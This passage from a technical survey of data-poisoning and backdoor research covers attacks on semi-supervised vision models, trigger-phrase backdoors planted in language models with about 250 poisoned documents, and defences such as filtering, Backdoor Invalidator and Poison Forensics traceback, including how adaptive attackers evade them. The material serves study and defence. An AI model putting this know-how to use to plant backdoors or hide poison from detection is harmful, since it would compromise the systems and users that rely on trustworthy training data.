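| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The history of A from epoch 0 to 2 is [0.4, 0.4, 0.9]. B has the same history from epoch 1 to 3, so the influence value of A on B is 0, which indicates the strongest possible influence. C's history from epoch 1 to 3 is [0.1, 0.2, 0.9], so the influence value of A on C is $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.13$. All three images end with the same prediction, but only B's earlier predictions also match A's from one epoch before.

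The defence scores each image by averaging its influence values over the five images with the lowest values. In a FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 with 0.2% poison, ordinary images averaged about $2 \times 10^{-2}$. Planted images averaged $3 \times 10^{-5}$, and all of them scored below $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Carlini found the same complete separation between planted and ordinary images in further runs with FixMatch and MixMatch on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Averaging over two to ten images instead of five gave similar results.

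When the attack had failed, the defence still found all the planted images but wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 that is about 50 images, so if the attacker had planted 50, recall would be 100% and precision about 50%. This low precision is harmless here because deleting 0.1% of the clean data had no significant effect on accuracy. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, which also change together and add little to training.

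The defence doubles the GPU time needed for training, because the developer has to train a model on the poisoned data to collect the histories, delete the suspicious images and train again. On CIFAR-10 that takes 40 hours instead of 20. Carlini warned that later attacks would probably defeat the defence. The perfect separation comes from tests against an attacker who wasn't trying to avoid the defence. An attacker who knew about it might try to plant images whose predictions also respond to many clean ones.

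### Since 2021

Carlini predicted that other ways of learning from unlabelled data would be similarly vulnerable. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) confirmed this for contrastive learning, in which a network learns general image features without labels and developers then build classifiers on top of it. Planted images made those classifiers mislabel inputs the attacker had chosen, and the defences tested either made the features less useful or required a large clean dataset. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) showed that attackers can also manipulate models that keep adapting to unlabelled inputs after release.

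Recent defences for semi-supervised learning often target a different attack. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against hidden triggers, which the next section covers. It works partly by blurring the triggers out of the images, but a path of unlabelled images contains no trigger.

Developers now often start from a large vision model pre-trained on millions of images. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) found that pseudo-labels still help such models, especially when several models produce them together. Carlini's networks had 1.4 million parameters and were mostly trained from scratch, so his success rates may not carry over. A large pre-trained model may already recognise the target with confidence before the false label can reach it. But many of these models are public, and an attacker with the starting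 parameters can build the short path that worked in eight of ten trials.

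## Hidden triggers planted in unlabelled data

A backdoor works on any image that carries the trigger, unlike the path attack in the previous section, which changes the label of one chosen image. The MNIST backdoor in the opening section relied on relabelling the stamped images, which an attacker who can add only unlabelled images can't do. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) still planted backdoors by poisoning at most 0.2% of the training images. In 14 of 18 tests, the model put more than 80% of the images carrying the trigger in the attacker's chosen class.

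### Why earlier backdoors failed

Shejwalkar and colleagues first tested existing attacks on CIFAR-10 by planting 100 unlabelled images, or 0.2% of the data. They assumed an attacker who knows the classes and the learning method, but not the training data or the network's design. They measured success as the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target class when the trigger is added.

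| Attack | Planted images | Success against FixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| DeHiB | Images from several classes, altered so that a model reads them as the target class, plus a trigger | 0.9% |
| Clean-label BadNets | Target-class images with small bright squares | 10.2% |
| Narcissus | Target-class images with a pattern computed to make a model more confident of that class | 1.3% |

FixMatch assigns pseudo-labels to unlabelled images and trains on heavily distorted copies of them. A backdoor therefore works only if FixMatch gives the planted image the target class as its pseudo-label and the trigger survives the distortion.

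DeHiB fails the first condition because even moderate noise cancels the tiny pixel changes it calculates to mislead a model. The planted images receive many different labels, so the model doesn't learn to connect the trigger with any one class. The small squares fail the second condition. The planted images get the right label because they belong to the target class, but the distortions often crop or cover the squares.

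Tests on fully labelled data support this diagnosis. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the small squares succeeded 83.4% of the time in ordinary training but never when training included heavy distortion. The Narcissus pattern still succeeded 99.5% of the time under heavy distortion, because each planted image already had the target label. Its failure in semi-supervised learning must therefore come mainly from the missing label. Shejwalkar and colleagues also attribute the failure to cropping, but this result suggests that cropping matters much less for Narcissus.

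### A faint grid over the whole image

They drew three lessons from these failures:

- The planted images should come from the target class, as in a clean-label attack.
- The trigger should cover the whole image.
- The trigger should withstand noise and repeat, so that any surviving part of it is enough.

One trigger is a regular grid of pixels brightened by 10 to 40 levels out of 255. The attacker adds it to a few images of the target class, such as horses, and uploads them without labels.

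Early in training, the model learns what a horse looks like from the labelled images, so it labels the planted horse images correctly. These images then become training examples that all contain the grid. The model comes to rely on the grid because it is a much simpler feature than the shape of a horse. In a recorded FixMatch run, the backdoor's success rate rose, after a short delay, as more planted images received the target label.

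The table shows the success rates on the three datasets from the previous section and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. ReMixMatch and FlexMatch are later variants of MixMatch and FixMatch.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3% | 51.1% | 82.2% | 97.1% |
| UDA | 81.5% | 95.5% | 57.1% | not run |
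| FixMatch | 88.1% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| FlexMatch | 87.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | not run |

The poisoning rate was 0.2%, except for UDA on CIFAR-10, where it was 0.1%. Accuracy on clean images never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. The CIFAR-100 figures come from single runs, and the others are medians of three or five runs.

The attack worked best at poisoning rates between 0.2% and 0.4%. At higher rates, some planted images received labels other than the target class, which weakened the link between the grid and that class.

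The backdoor's strength also depends on the target class. On CIFAR-10, FixMatch recognised only 72% of birds and 65% of cats, so fewer planted birds and cats received the correct pseudo-label and the backdoor was weaker. Carlini's path attack, by contrast, worked best when the desired label was "bird" or "cat". Perhaps the label of a class that the model often confuses with others spreads easily along a path, but such a class is less suitable for an attack that needs correct pseudo-labels.

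Shejwalkar and colleagues also tried to combine the two attacks, using a series of blended images to spread the label from a clean image to a copy with a bright grid. This rarely worked, probably because the grid was too faint in many of the blends for the model to learn from it.

Five general defences against backdoors gave little protection. The most effective, which retrains the model to imitate a partly repaired copy of itself, cut the attack's success rate against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 64.0% but lowered accuracy by five points. Another defence looks for training examples whose loss falls unusually fast, a common sign of a backdoor. It failed because heavy distortion keeps the loss on planted images about as high as on clean ones.

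### Making the planted images harder to recognise

Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, also started from the fact that the model, not the attacker, labels the poison, but focused on the content of the planted images rather than the trigger. They added a conspicuous pattern to the four corners of 500 target-class images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, and varied how hard the images were to recognise.

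With no other alteration, the attack on FixMatch succeeded 73.7% of the time on average, but the rate differed greatly between target classes. Also changing each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255, in a way calculated to confuse a classifier, raised the average to 93.6%. With changes of up to 32 levels, the attack failed. Similarly, blending each image with one from another class worked consistently when the other image made up 40% of the blend, but failed at 60%. The highest average success rate reported was 96.9%.

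Connor and Emanuele attribute the peak to two opposing effects. If the planted images are easy to recognise, they get the target label, but the model can classify them by their content without relying much on the trigger. If they are very hard to recognise, their pseudo-labels spread over many classes, and the model learns to ignore the trigger. In between, most of the images get the target label and establish a weak backdoor, while the confusing ones push the model to rely on the trigger. The success rate stayed low for much of the training, then rose suddenly as planted images with other labels switched to the target class.

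They then varied the two kinds of image separately. When the target class was "automobile", replacing 50 of 500 unmodified images with strongly blended ones made the attack much more effective. In another test, all the images started out moderately altered. Replacing 25 of them with strongly altered ones helped slightly, but replacing 125 made the attack fail.

The two groups agree that the planted images should mostly receive the target label and that the trigger must survive distortion. Both also found that ships make a poor target class, and both suspect that some classes are so easy to recognise that the model doesn't need the trigger.

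Researchers disagree about how large the trigger must be. In Connor and Emanuele's experiments, a single 8-by-8-pixel patch, covering one sixteenth of the image, succeeded 94.5% of the time, while a 4-by-4 patch succeeded 1.4% of the time. A trigger therefore doesn't have to cover the whole image, as long as enough of it usually survives.

However, a grid over the whole image may need less poison. Connor and Emanuele's attack failed at poisoning rates below 0.6%, which is three times the rate Shejwalkar and colleagues used. The comparison is not exact, because Connor and Emanuele also trained for half as many steps. Their evidence is also narrower, coming almost entirely from FixMatch on CIFAR-10. In their one test on UDA, the attack succeeded 59.5% of the time.

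### Backdoor Invalidator

In 2025 Wang and colleagues proposed Backdoor Invalidator, a three-part defence that changes how the model trains without trying to identify the poisoned images.

The first part slightly blurs every image, which removes much of a fine grid but leaves larger shapes visible.

The second part applies early in training, when backdoors usually form. The model doesn't learn from a pseudo-label such as "bird", but from labels such as "not a horse" and "not a truck". It marks an unlabelled image as "not class $j$" with probability

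$$(1 - g_j)\,\sigma$$

where $g_j$ is the current probability of class $j$, and $\sigma$ is the share of unlabelled images for which the model gives the same label to the lightly and heavily altered copies. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.4 and the model gives a planted image a 70% chance of being a bird and a 10% chance of being a horse. It marks the image "not a horse" with probability 0.36 and "not a bird" with probability 0.12. Wang and colleagues argue that a model can easily link a trigger to one class, but finds it much harder to learn that the trigger rules out all the others.

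The third part mixes unlabelled images with labelled ones later in training, always giving the labelled image at least half the weight. If a labelled horse makes up 70% of a mixture and a planted bird 30%, the mixture's label is also 70% horse and 30% bird. The trigger is still visible, so over many mixtures it appears with every class.

The defence cut the attacks' average success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. Wang and colleagues tested five attacks, but the 84.7% can only describe the two strong ones, the grid and a trigger hidden in the image's frequencies, because the other three seldom worked even without the defence. The next table shows how each part of the defence performed alone against the grid, with FixMatch as the learning method.

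| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 93.8% | 71.1% | 91.8% |
| Blur | 92.6% | 8.9% | 59.4% | 11.2% |
| "Not this class" labels | 86.4% | 1.2% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Mixing | 93.9% | 26.7% | 70.4% | 53.8% |
| All three | 93.4% | 2.5% | 65.4% | 3.2% |

The "not this class" labels stop the backdoor almost completely but greatly reduce accuracy. They may work partly because the model learns less from unlabelled images of any kind. Mixing restores much of the lost accuracy, but not all of it on CIFAR-100, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that the defence doesn't sacrifice accuracy. The defence also depends on having enough labels. With four labels per class on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 88.6% for FixMatch on clean data with the same number of labels. When the attacker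 poisoned every unlabelled image of the target class on CIFAR-100, the grid still succeeded 21.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it, or against the large patch that worked for Connor and Emanuele. A slight blur wouldn't remove that patch, though the other two parts of the defence might still stop it. Starting from a network already trained on clean photographs may be an easier precaution. When they did this in a separate experiment, the grid was much less successful, especially early in training.

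### Poisoned documents in language-model training

Language models also begin by training on unlabelled data, in their case huge collections of text. But they don't need pseudo-labels, because they learn to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, so each token serves as the label for the preceding text. Anyone who can add a document therefore controls both its inputs and its labels, which removes the attacker's main difficulty in semi-supervised learning.

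*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly and colleagues, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough, at every model size tested, to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

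Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

Larger models normally train on more clean text. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. The same number of poisoned documents still worked about equally well.

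This changes what a poisoning rate means. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The smallest model normally trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, which gives poisoning rates of

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\text{ billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The attack worked on both models with 250 documents. If it needed a fixed share of the data, poisoning the largest model at the higher rate would take about 5,400.

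In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many appeared in the same training batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that it requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, regardless of how many poisoned examples each update includes.

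The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed nearly constant when the researchers fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In that case, the attacker wrote both the requests and the model's answers.

The largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and these models learned only to produce gibberish, a behaviour the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without further training. The experiments don't show that 250 documents in the initial training text could plant a more harmful behaviour, or that such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the poisoned data had been distributed.

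### Filtering images and captions before training

Many vision models train on images paired with captions from the web, and an attacker can poison this data without making any single pair look wrong. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) proposed a filter that looks for relationships between pairs. They reasoned that a small set of poisoned pairs must push the model in the same direction to have any effect, and that this often leaves a shared pattern in the data.

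TraceGuard uses the public model CLIP to convert each image and caption into a list of numbers, so that it can measure how similar they are. It then calculates six features for each pair. One of them finds the ten images most similar to the pair's own image and compares their captions with the pair's caption:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e(y_i)\cdot e(y_j)$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of ten neighbours and $e(y_i)$ is the list of numbers for caption $y_i$. A photograph of a dog with a caption about a toaster gets a low value, because similar photographs have captions about dogs. Other features measure how often a phrase recurs across the dataset and whether deleting it makes the caption fit the neighbouring images better.

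The filter combines the features into five rankings, from most to least suspicious, and counts how many of them place a pair in their top 10%. It then chooses how much data to remove. For each of several fractions $p$, it takes the most suspicious pairs and calculates the contrast $c$, the difference between their average count and that of the remaining pairs. It selects the fraction with the highest value of

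$$p\,(c - 2)$$

For example, if the top 5% of pairs have an average count of 4 and the rest average about 0.3, the value is roughly $0.05 \times 1.7 = 0.085$. If the top 10% average 2.8 and the rest about 0.24, the value falls to about 0.056, so the filter uses 5%. It may then adjust the selection, for instance by removing every pair that shares a rare phrase common among the suspects.

Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned pairs and 23.0% of the clean ones. In models trained on the filtered data, measured attack success was at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks.

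Removing most of the poisoned data does not always stop an attack. In the ToxicTextCLIP attack, the filter caught 91.3% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing every poisoned pair in a separate run cut the success rate to 1.6%, so the few pairs that the filter missed were enough to sustain the attack.

The filter also removes data when none is poisoned. It discarded 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets from a single source and 20% of the data in a clean mixture of sources. Its rule for choosing what fraction to remove does not allow zero.

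Unlike Wang and colleagues, Li and colleagues tested attackers who knew the defence. Changing both the images and the wording in the BadCLIP++ attack reduced the share of poison caught from 100% to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 8%. An attack on image search avoided this trade-off. Alternating between two wordings reduced the share caught from 100% to 12.7%, and the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time after filtering, compared with 1.6% for the original version.

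Li and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate of BadCLIP++. At 20%, TraceGuard found all the poison and reduced the attack's success rate from 99.2% to 4.0%. At each of the four non-zero rates below 5% that they tested, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data, none of it poisoned.

A low poisoning rate can't fully explain why the filter misses poison. In the main test, TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ poison, although the published removal figures imply that it made up only about 0.3% of the data. The filter removed 5% of the dataset to find it, so precision was about 6%. The other examples in the dataset also seem to affect what the filter catches. It missed nearly all the BadCLIP++ poison when the researchers mixed that attack with three others. When they mixed it with only one, the filter caught all the BadCLIP++ poison but less than 5% of the other attack's.

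## Tracing poison by clustering and unlearning

The filters in the previous section look for poison before anyone knows what it does. Once an attack has succeeded, an investigator also has the input that fooled the model and the wrong label it gave. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) uses this evidence to find the poisoned training examples. Its method repeatedly splits the training data into two clusters and discards a cluster if the model would make the same error just as confidently without it. In nine tests, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poison, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison.

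### The traceback problem

The investigator has the trained model, the training program, the full training set and one misclassification event, which is an input $x_a$ and the wrong label $y_a$. The investigator doesn't know the type of attack or how many examples the attacker planted. The attacker may control up to half of the training data and may know about the traceback method, but can't change the training program or the trained model's parameters.

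Tracing aims to find the poison that caused a particular error. If two attackers have independently poisoned the same model, attributing an error caused by the first to the second's examples counts as a mistake. Speed matters less than it does for a filter, because the attack is already over. If the developer has recorded where each example came from, the result can help identify a dishonest supplier or a breached server.

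A traceback can also find poison that never passed through a filter. For instance, an attacker might break into the server and add poison after the developer has filtered the data but before training starts.

Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins use logs to trace each event back to its cause. Training leaves no such record, because every example may have slightly changed every parameter.

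### Why the search is for groups

One way to trace poison is to score each training example with influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if that example were missing. Shan and colleagues tried this on BadNet, a backdoor attack that stamps a yellow square on training images and relabels them. On CIFAR-10, precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

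They say the accuracy is poor because poison usually works as a group. If 5,000 stamped images have planted a backdoor, training without any one of them would hardly change the model's answer, because it would still learn from the other 4,999. Each poisoned image can therefore look almost harmless by itself. The single point that shifted a support vector machine earlier in this report was an exception, possible because the training set had only 100 images.

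Testing every possible group is infeasible because 50,000 images have $2^{50{,}000}$ subsets. The method instead groups examples that affect the model in similar ways, then tests whether the error depends on a group, without measuring how much each member contributed.

### The test of innocence

Let $F$ be the model trained on the full dataset $D$, and let $F^-$ be the model that training would produce without a group $D_1$. The method clears the group if

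$$\ell(F^-(x_a), y_a) \le \ell(F(x_a), y_a)$$

The loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which equals $-\ln p$ when the model gives the label a probability of $p$. A low loss on the attacker's label $y_a$ means the model is confident in the wrong answer. Removing the poison should sharply reduce that confidence, while removing clean data should not reduce it, because the poison then makes up a larger share of the training set.

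Shan and colleagues support this test with a short proof. Let $\alpha$ be the clean share of the training data, and let $L_b$ and $L_p$ be a model's average loss on clean and poisoned inputs. Ideal training chooses $F$ to minimise $\alpha L_b + (1-\alpha) L_p$. Without $D_1$, the clean share becomes $\alpha^-$, and $F^-$ minimises the same expression with $\alpha^-$ in place of $\alpha$. Each model must do at least as well as the other on its own mixture, which gives two inequalities. Multiplying the first by $\alpha^-$ and the second by $\alpha$, then adding them, cancels $L_b$ and leaves

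$$(\alpha - \alpha^-)\,\bigl(L_p(F) - L_p(F^-)\bigr) \ge 0$$

If removing the group lowers the loss on poisoned inputs, the second factor is positive, so $\alpha^-$ is at most $\alpha$. The remaining data is then at least as heavily poisoned as the full dataset.

This is weaker than showing that the removed group contains no poison, because a group with 5% poison could pass the test in a dataset with 10% poison. The method therefore relies on clustering to produce entirely clean groups, and Shan and colleagues report that in practice it did.

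The proof also has a gap when the loss stays the same. The inequality is then $0 \ge 0$, which gives no information about the group, but the group still passes the test. This could matter for a large network that fits clean and poisoned data equally well, because removing half of the poison might leave the backdoor at full strength. A second theorem accounts for the limited size of real datasets but assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Both theorems concern the average loss over many poisoned inputs, but the investigator usually has only one. The main evidence for the test is therefore experimental.

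### The algorithm

The search starts with the whole training set under suspicion.

1. For each training example, compute how the model's parameters would change if it unlearned that example.
2. Sort the examples still under suspicion into two clusters with similar effects.
3. For each cluster, make a copy of the model unlearn it, and compute the copy's loss on the misclassification event.
4. If the loss has not risen for one of the clusters, clear that cluster.
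5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining examples. When the method can't clear either cluster, accuse everything that is left.

Step 1 uses a gradient as a cheap estimate. Shan and colleagues invent a label, NULL, which means "no knowledge learned" and gives every class the same probability. They then compute

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(F(x), \text{NULL})$$

where $\theta$ contains only the parameters of the network's last layer. For a standard classifier this has a simple form. Let $h$ be the list of features that the last layer receives for image $x$, let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives class $k$, and let $K$ be the number of classes. The gradient for the weights of class $k$ is

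$$\Bigl(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)\,h$$

Two images therefore have similar gradients if the model puts them in the same class and represents them with similar features. A stamped image of a truck and a stamped image of a frog can have similar gradients because the model gives both the attacker's label, largely due to the stamp.

The formula also suggests why the NULL label is useful. With the image's training label, the term in brackets would be close to zero for every image the model has learned well, leaving little to cluster. With NULL and ten classes, the term is about 0.9 for the class the model confidently predicts and −0.1 for the others.

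For large networks, the method uses a random 1% of the last layer's weights. In a test on ImageNet, using 0.1% or 5% instead changed precision and recall by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Step 2 uses K-means clustering, which picks two centres, then repeatedly assigns each example to the nearer one and moves each centre to the average of its examples. A variant that works on small batches lets several computers share the work.

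Step 3 could retrain the model from scratch without each cluster, but this would be slow. Unlearning methods designed for privacy can guarantee that a model has forgotten someone's data, but they also become unsuitable when the number of examples is large. Shan and colleagues therefore use a rougher method. They continue training the original model to minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_1} \ell(F(x), \text{NULL}) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus D_1} \ell(F(x), y)$$

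The first sum trains the model to make uncertain predictions on the images in the cluster. The second keeps it accurate on all the other training data, including the clusters already cleared.

Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images carry a trigger, and the first split puts 30,000 clean images in one cluster and everything else in the other. Unlearning the clean cluster doesn't raise the loss on the event, so the method clears that cluster. It then splits the remaining 20,000 images, clears another clean cluster, and continues until only the 5,000 images with the trigger are left.

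The next split divides the stamped images themselves, say into halves of 2,500. If the method retrained the model exactly without one half, the other half might be enough to keep the backdoor working, and the test could wrongly clear half of the poison. The rough unlearning method avoids this by teaching the model that one half has no particular class and the other belongs to the attacker's class. If the model can't tell the halves apart, the best compromise with ten classes is to give the attacker's class a probability of 55%, halfway between 10% and 100%. The resulting loss of 0.60 is much higher than a working backdoor's, so the method clears neither half and the search ends. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) showed that unlearning is less dependable when several contributors hold the poison, using attacks that a later section covers.

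### What the losses mean

The published losses are easier to interpret when converted to probabilities with $p = e^{-\ell}$. The table shows the average loss on the event for two attacks on CIFAR-10, with the corresponding probability of the attacker's label in brackets. Bullseye Polytope is a clean-label attack on a single target image.

| Attack | Original model | After unlearning a clean cluster | After unlearning a poisoned cluster |
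|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.09 (91%) | 0.02 (98%) | 6.91 (0.1%) |
| Bullseye Polytope | 0.61 (54%) | 0.39 (68%) | 8.81 (0.015%) |

For both attacks, unlearning clean data made the model more confident in the wrong answer, as the theory predicts. Unlearning the poison almost eliminated that confidence. A completely unsure model would give each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.30. The much higher losses in the last column suggest that the model returned to confidently predicting another class, presumably the correct one.

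For these attacks, the two outcomes differ so much (a loss of 0.02 versus 6.91) that even a crude approximation of unlearning should be enough to distinguish them.

### The attacks and the results

Shan and colleagues tested three attacks in which the attacker changes labels:

- BadNet, described above.
- Trojan, which uses a trigger of 59 by 59 pixels, optimised to make the attack more successful. The victim was a face recognition model trained on VGGFace, with 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people.
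- A physical backdoor, in which a real pair of eyeglasses is the trigger. The training set had only 762 photographs.

They also tested three clean-label attacks. Bullseye Polytope makes tiny changes to a few images so that a pre-trained network represents them as points surrounding the target image. The classifier then gives the target their label. Witches' Brew changes images so that their gradients match the gradient that would make the model misclassify the target. The third attack targets a malware detector trained on EMBER, a dataset of 600,000 Windows programs. The attack's trigger is a combination of 128 features that the detector associates with harmless software.

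| Attack | Dataset | Poisoning rate | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNet | ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan | VGGFace | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical backdoor | Faces with eyeglasses | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
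| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

In the first row, the BadNet attack poisoned 5,000 of the 50,000 images. At 98.9% recall, the method finds 4,945 of them and misses 55. At 99.5% precision, it flags $4{,}945/0.995$, or about 4,970 images, so about 25 of the flagged images are clean. That is roughly one in every 1,800 clean images, but each mistake could lead to an accusation against an honest contributor.

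The precision for Bullseye Polytope is more impressive because a poisoning rate of 0.01% on CIFAR-10 means only five poisoned images. If the method wrongly flagged clean images as often as it did for BadNet, it would flag about 28 of them along with the five poisoned ones, for a precision of about 15%. The reported precision of 98.4% implies only about one wrongly flagged image in every 13 traces. The number of errors therefore seems to depend on the amount of poison, perhaps because the wrongly flagged images are the ones that lie next to the poisoned cluster.

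Each figure is an average over 1,000 misclassification events, and the standard deviations are at most 0.2 percentage points. But for the attacks that change labels, the 1,000 events come from ten poisoned models, 100 from each. Events from the same model share the same poison, so the small deviations are little indication of how much the results would vary across datasets and attackers.

Poison was harder to separate from clean data in the clean-label attacks. For BadNet on CIFAR-10, the average poisoned image was more than three times as far from the centre of the clean data as from the centre of the poison, and the search averaged 3.2 rounds. For Bullseye Polytope, a clean-label attack, the poisoned images lay in the gaps between clusters of clean images, and the search took 10.7 rounds.

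The run times are for one graphics processor and 12 ordinary processors. The slowest trace, on VGGFace, took 209 minutes, 83% of which was spent on clustering. Spreading the work over five machines cut the total to about 50 minutes.

### Defences used as traceback tools

Several existing defences also try to identify poisoned training examples, so an investigator could run one after an attack. Shan and colleagues adapted four of them.

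Two of these methods were designed for backdoors. Spectral Signature looks for an unusual pattern in how the network's features vary within the training data. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from the model, and the investigator can then flag as poisoned the training examples that activate the network's neurons in the same way as that trigger. The table gives their precision and recall, in that order, to the nearest percent. On each of the same five tasks, the clustering method had precision and recall of at least 97%.

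| Attack | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signature |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet, CIFAR-10 | 99%, 97% | 95%, 92% |
| BadNet, ImageNet | 91%, 97% | 96%, 94% |
| Trojan | 95%, 97% | 93%, 90% |
| Physical backdoor | 0%, 0% | 43%, 67% |
| Malware backdoor | 0%, 0% | 2%, 15% |

Both defences did well against BadNet and Trojan, which use a digital stamp. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small signal. In the other two cases it found no trigger, so the investigator had nothing to search for. The clustering method does not require knowing what the trigger looks like, because the event itself shows which behaviour to explain.

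The other two defences, Deep K-NN and a distance-based outlier filter, look for anomalies in the features of clean-label poison. Against Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, their precision ranged from 35% to 58% and their recall from 43% to 80%. This is better than random guessing, although Shan and colleagues describe the two as similar. With five poisoned images among 50,000, random accusations would have a precision of about 0.01%, whereas Deep K-NN reached 36%. Still, an investigator couldn't reasonably blame anyone on the basis of a method that is wrong about half the time or more.

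The comparison also favours the new method in one respect, because the defences were designed to work before an attack and so don't use the misclassification event. Their results show how much using that event helps, but not how well a different method built around it would perform.

### Poison that has little effect

Recall was lowest for the physical backdoor, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew attacks. Shan and colleagues suspected that the missed examples had contributed little to the attacks. The method groups examples by their effect on the model, so it may not group ineffective poison examples with the rest of the poison.

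They checked this for the physical backdoor by removing the poisoned photographs that the method had missed and repeating the attack. The attack's success rate fell by 0.08 percentage points. When they instead removed the same number of poisoned photographs at random, it fell by 1.02 points. The test supports their explanation but involves very few photographs, because with 10% of 762 photographs poisoned and a recall of 97.1%, the method misses about two.

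For Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, they varied how much the attacker could change each pixel, measured as a fraction of its full range.

| Largest change per pixel | Recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9% | 29.2% |
| 0.03 | 96.8% | 86.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| 0.09 | 99.4% | 97.6% |

Larger changes let the attacker put the poison closer to where it needs to be, so more of it takes effect and the method finds more of it. Precision showed no such trend and stayed between 98.4% and 99.4%.

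Missing an ineffective poisoned example does little harm if the investigator only wants to explain the error, but it matters more if the developer then deletes the flagged examples and retrains. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that retraining can bring a trigger back if some of the poison remains in the data. In the BadNet example, 55 stamped images would remain. They may have been the weakest of the 5,000 when the model had thousands of others to learn the trigger from, but a retrained model would have only these 55.

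### Attempts to hide the poison

An attacker who knows about the method can try to mislead it. Shan and colleagues assumed this attacker had complete knowledge of the training data, the model's design and the gradients used for clustering. The attacker could change every input value by up to 10% of its range and choose any position and colours for a trigger. They tested this attacker on seven of the nine combinations of attack and dataset, leaving out the physical and malware backdoors because their triggers are hard to change.

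The first countermeasure is designed to move each poisoned example's gradient closer to that of the nearest clean example while keeping the attack effective. The second fills the gap between the clean and poisoned clusters with extra "helper" images that don't contribute to the attack. The third is meant to split the poison into two distant clusters so that the method might clear one of them. The table compares results without each countermeasure and with the strongest version that left the attack working at all. For splitting, where the strength made little difference, it shows the version with the lowest attack success.

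| Countermeasure | Attack | Attack success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise | Trojan | 99.5% → 28.3% | 99.5% → 95.9% | 98.9% → 96.7% |
| Disguise | Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% → 8.7% | 98.4% → 95.9% | 96.8% → 95.1% |
| Helper images | Trojan | 99.8% → 21.0% | 99.8% → 94.1% | 99.9% → 98.7% |
| Helper images | Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% → 13.1% | 98.4% → 94.3% | 96.8% → 96.6% |
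| Splitting | Trojan | 99.8% → 97.1% | 99.8% → 97.3% | 99.9% → 96.9% |

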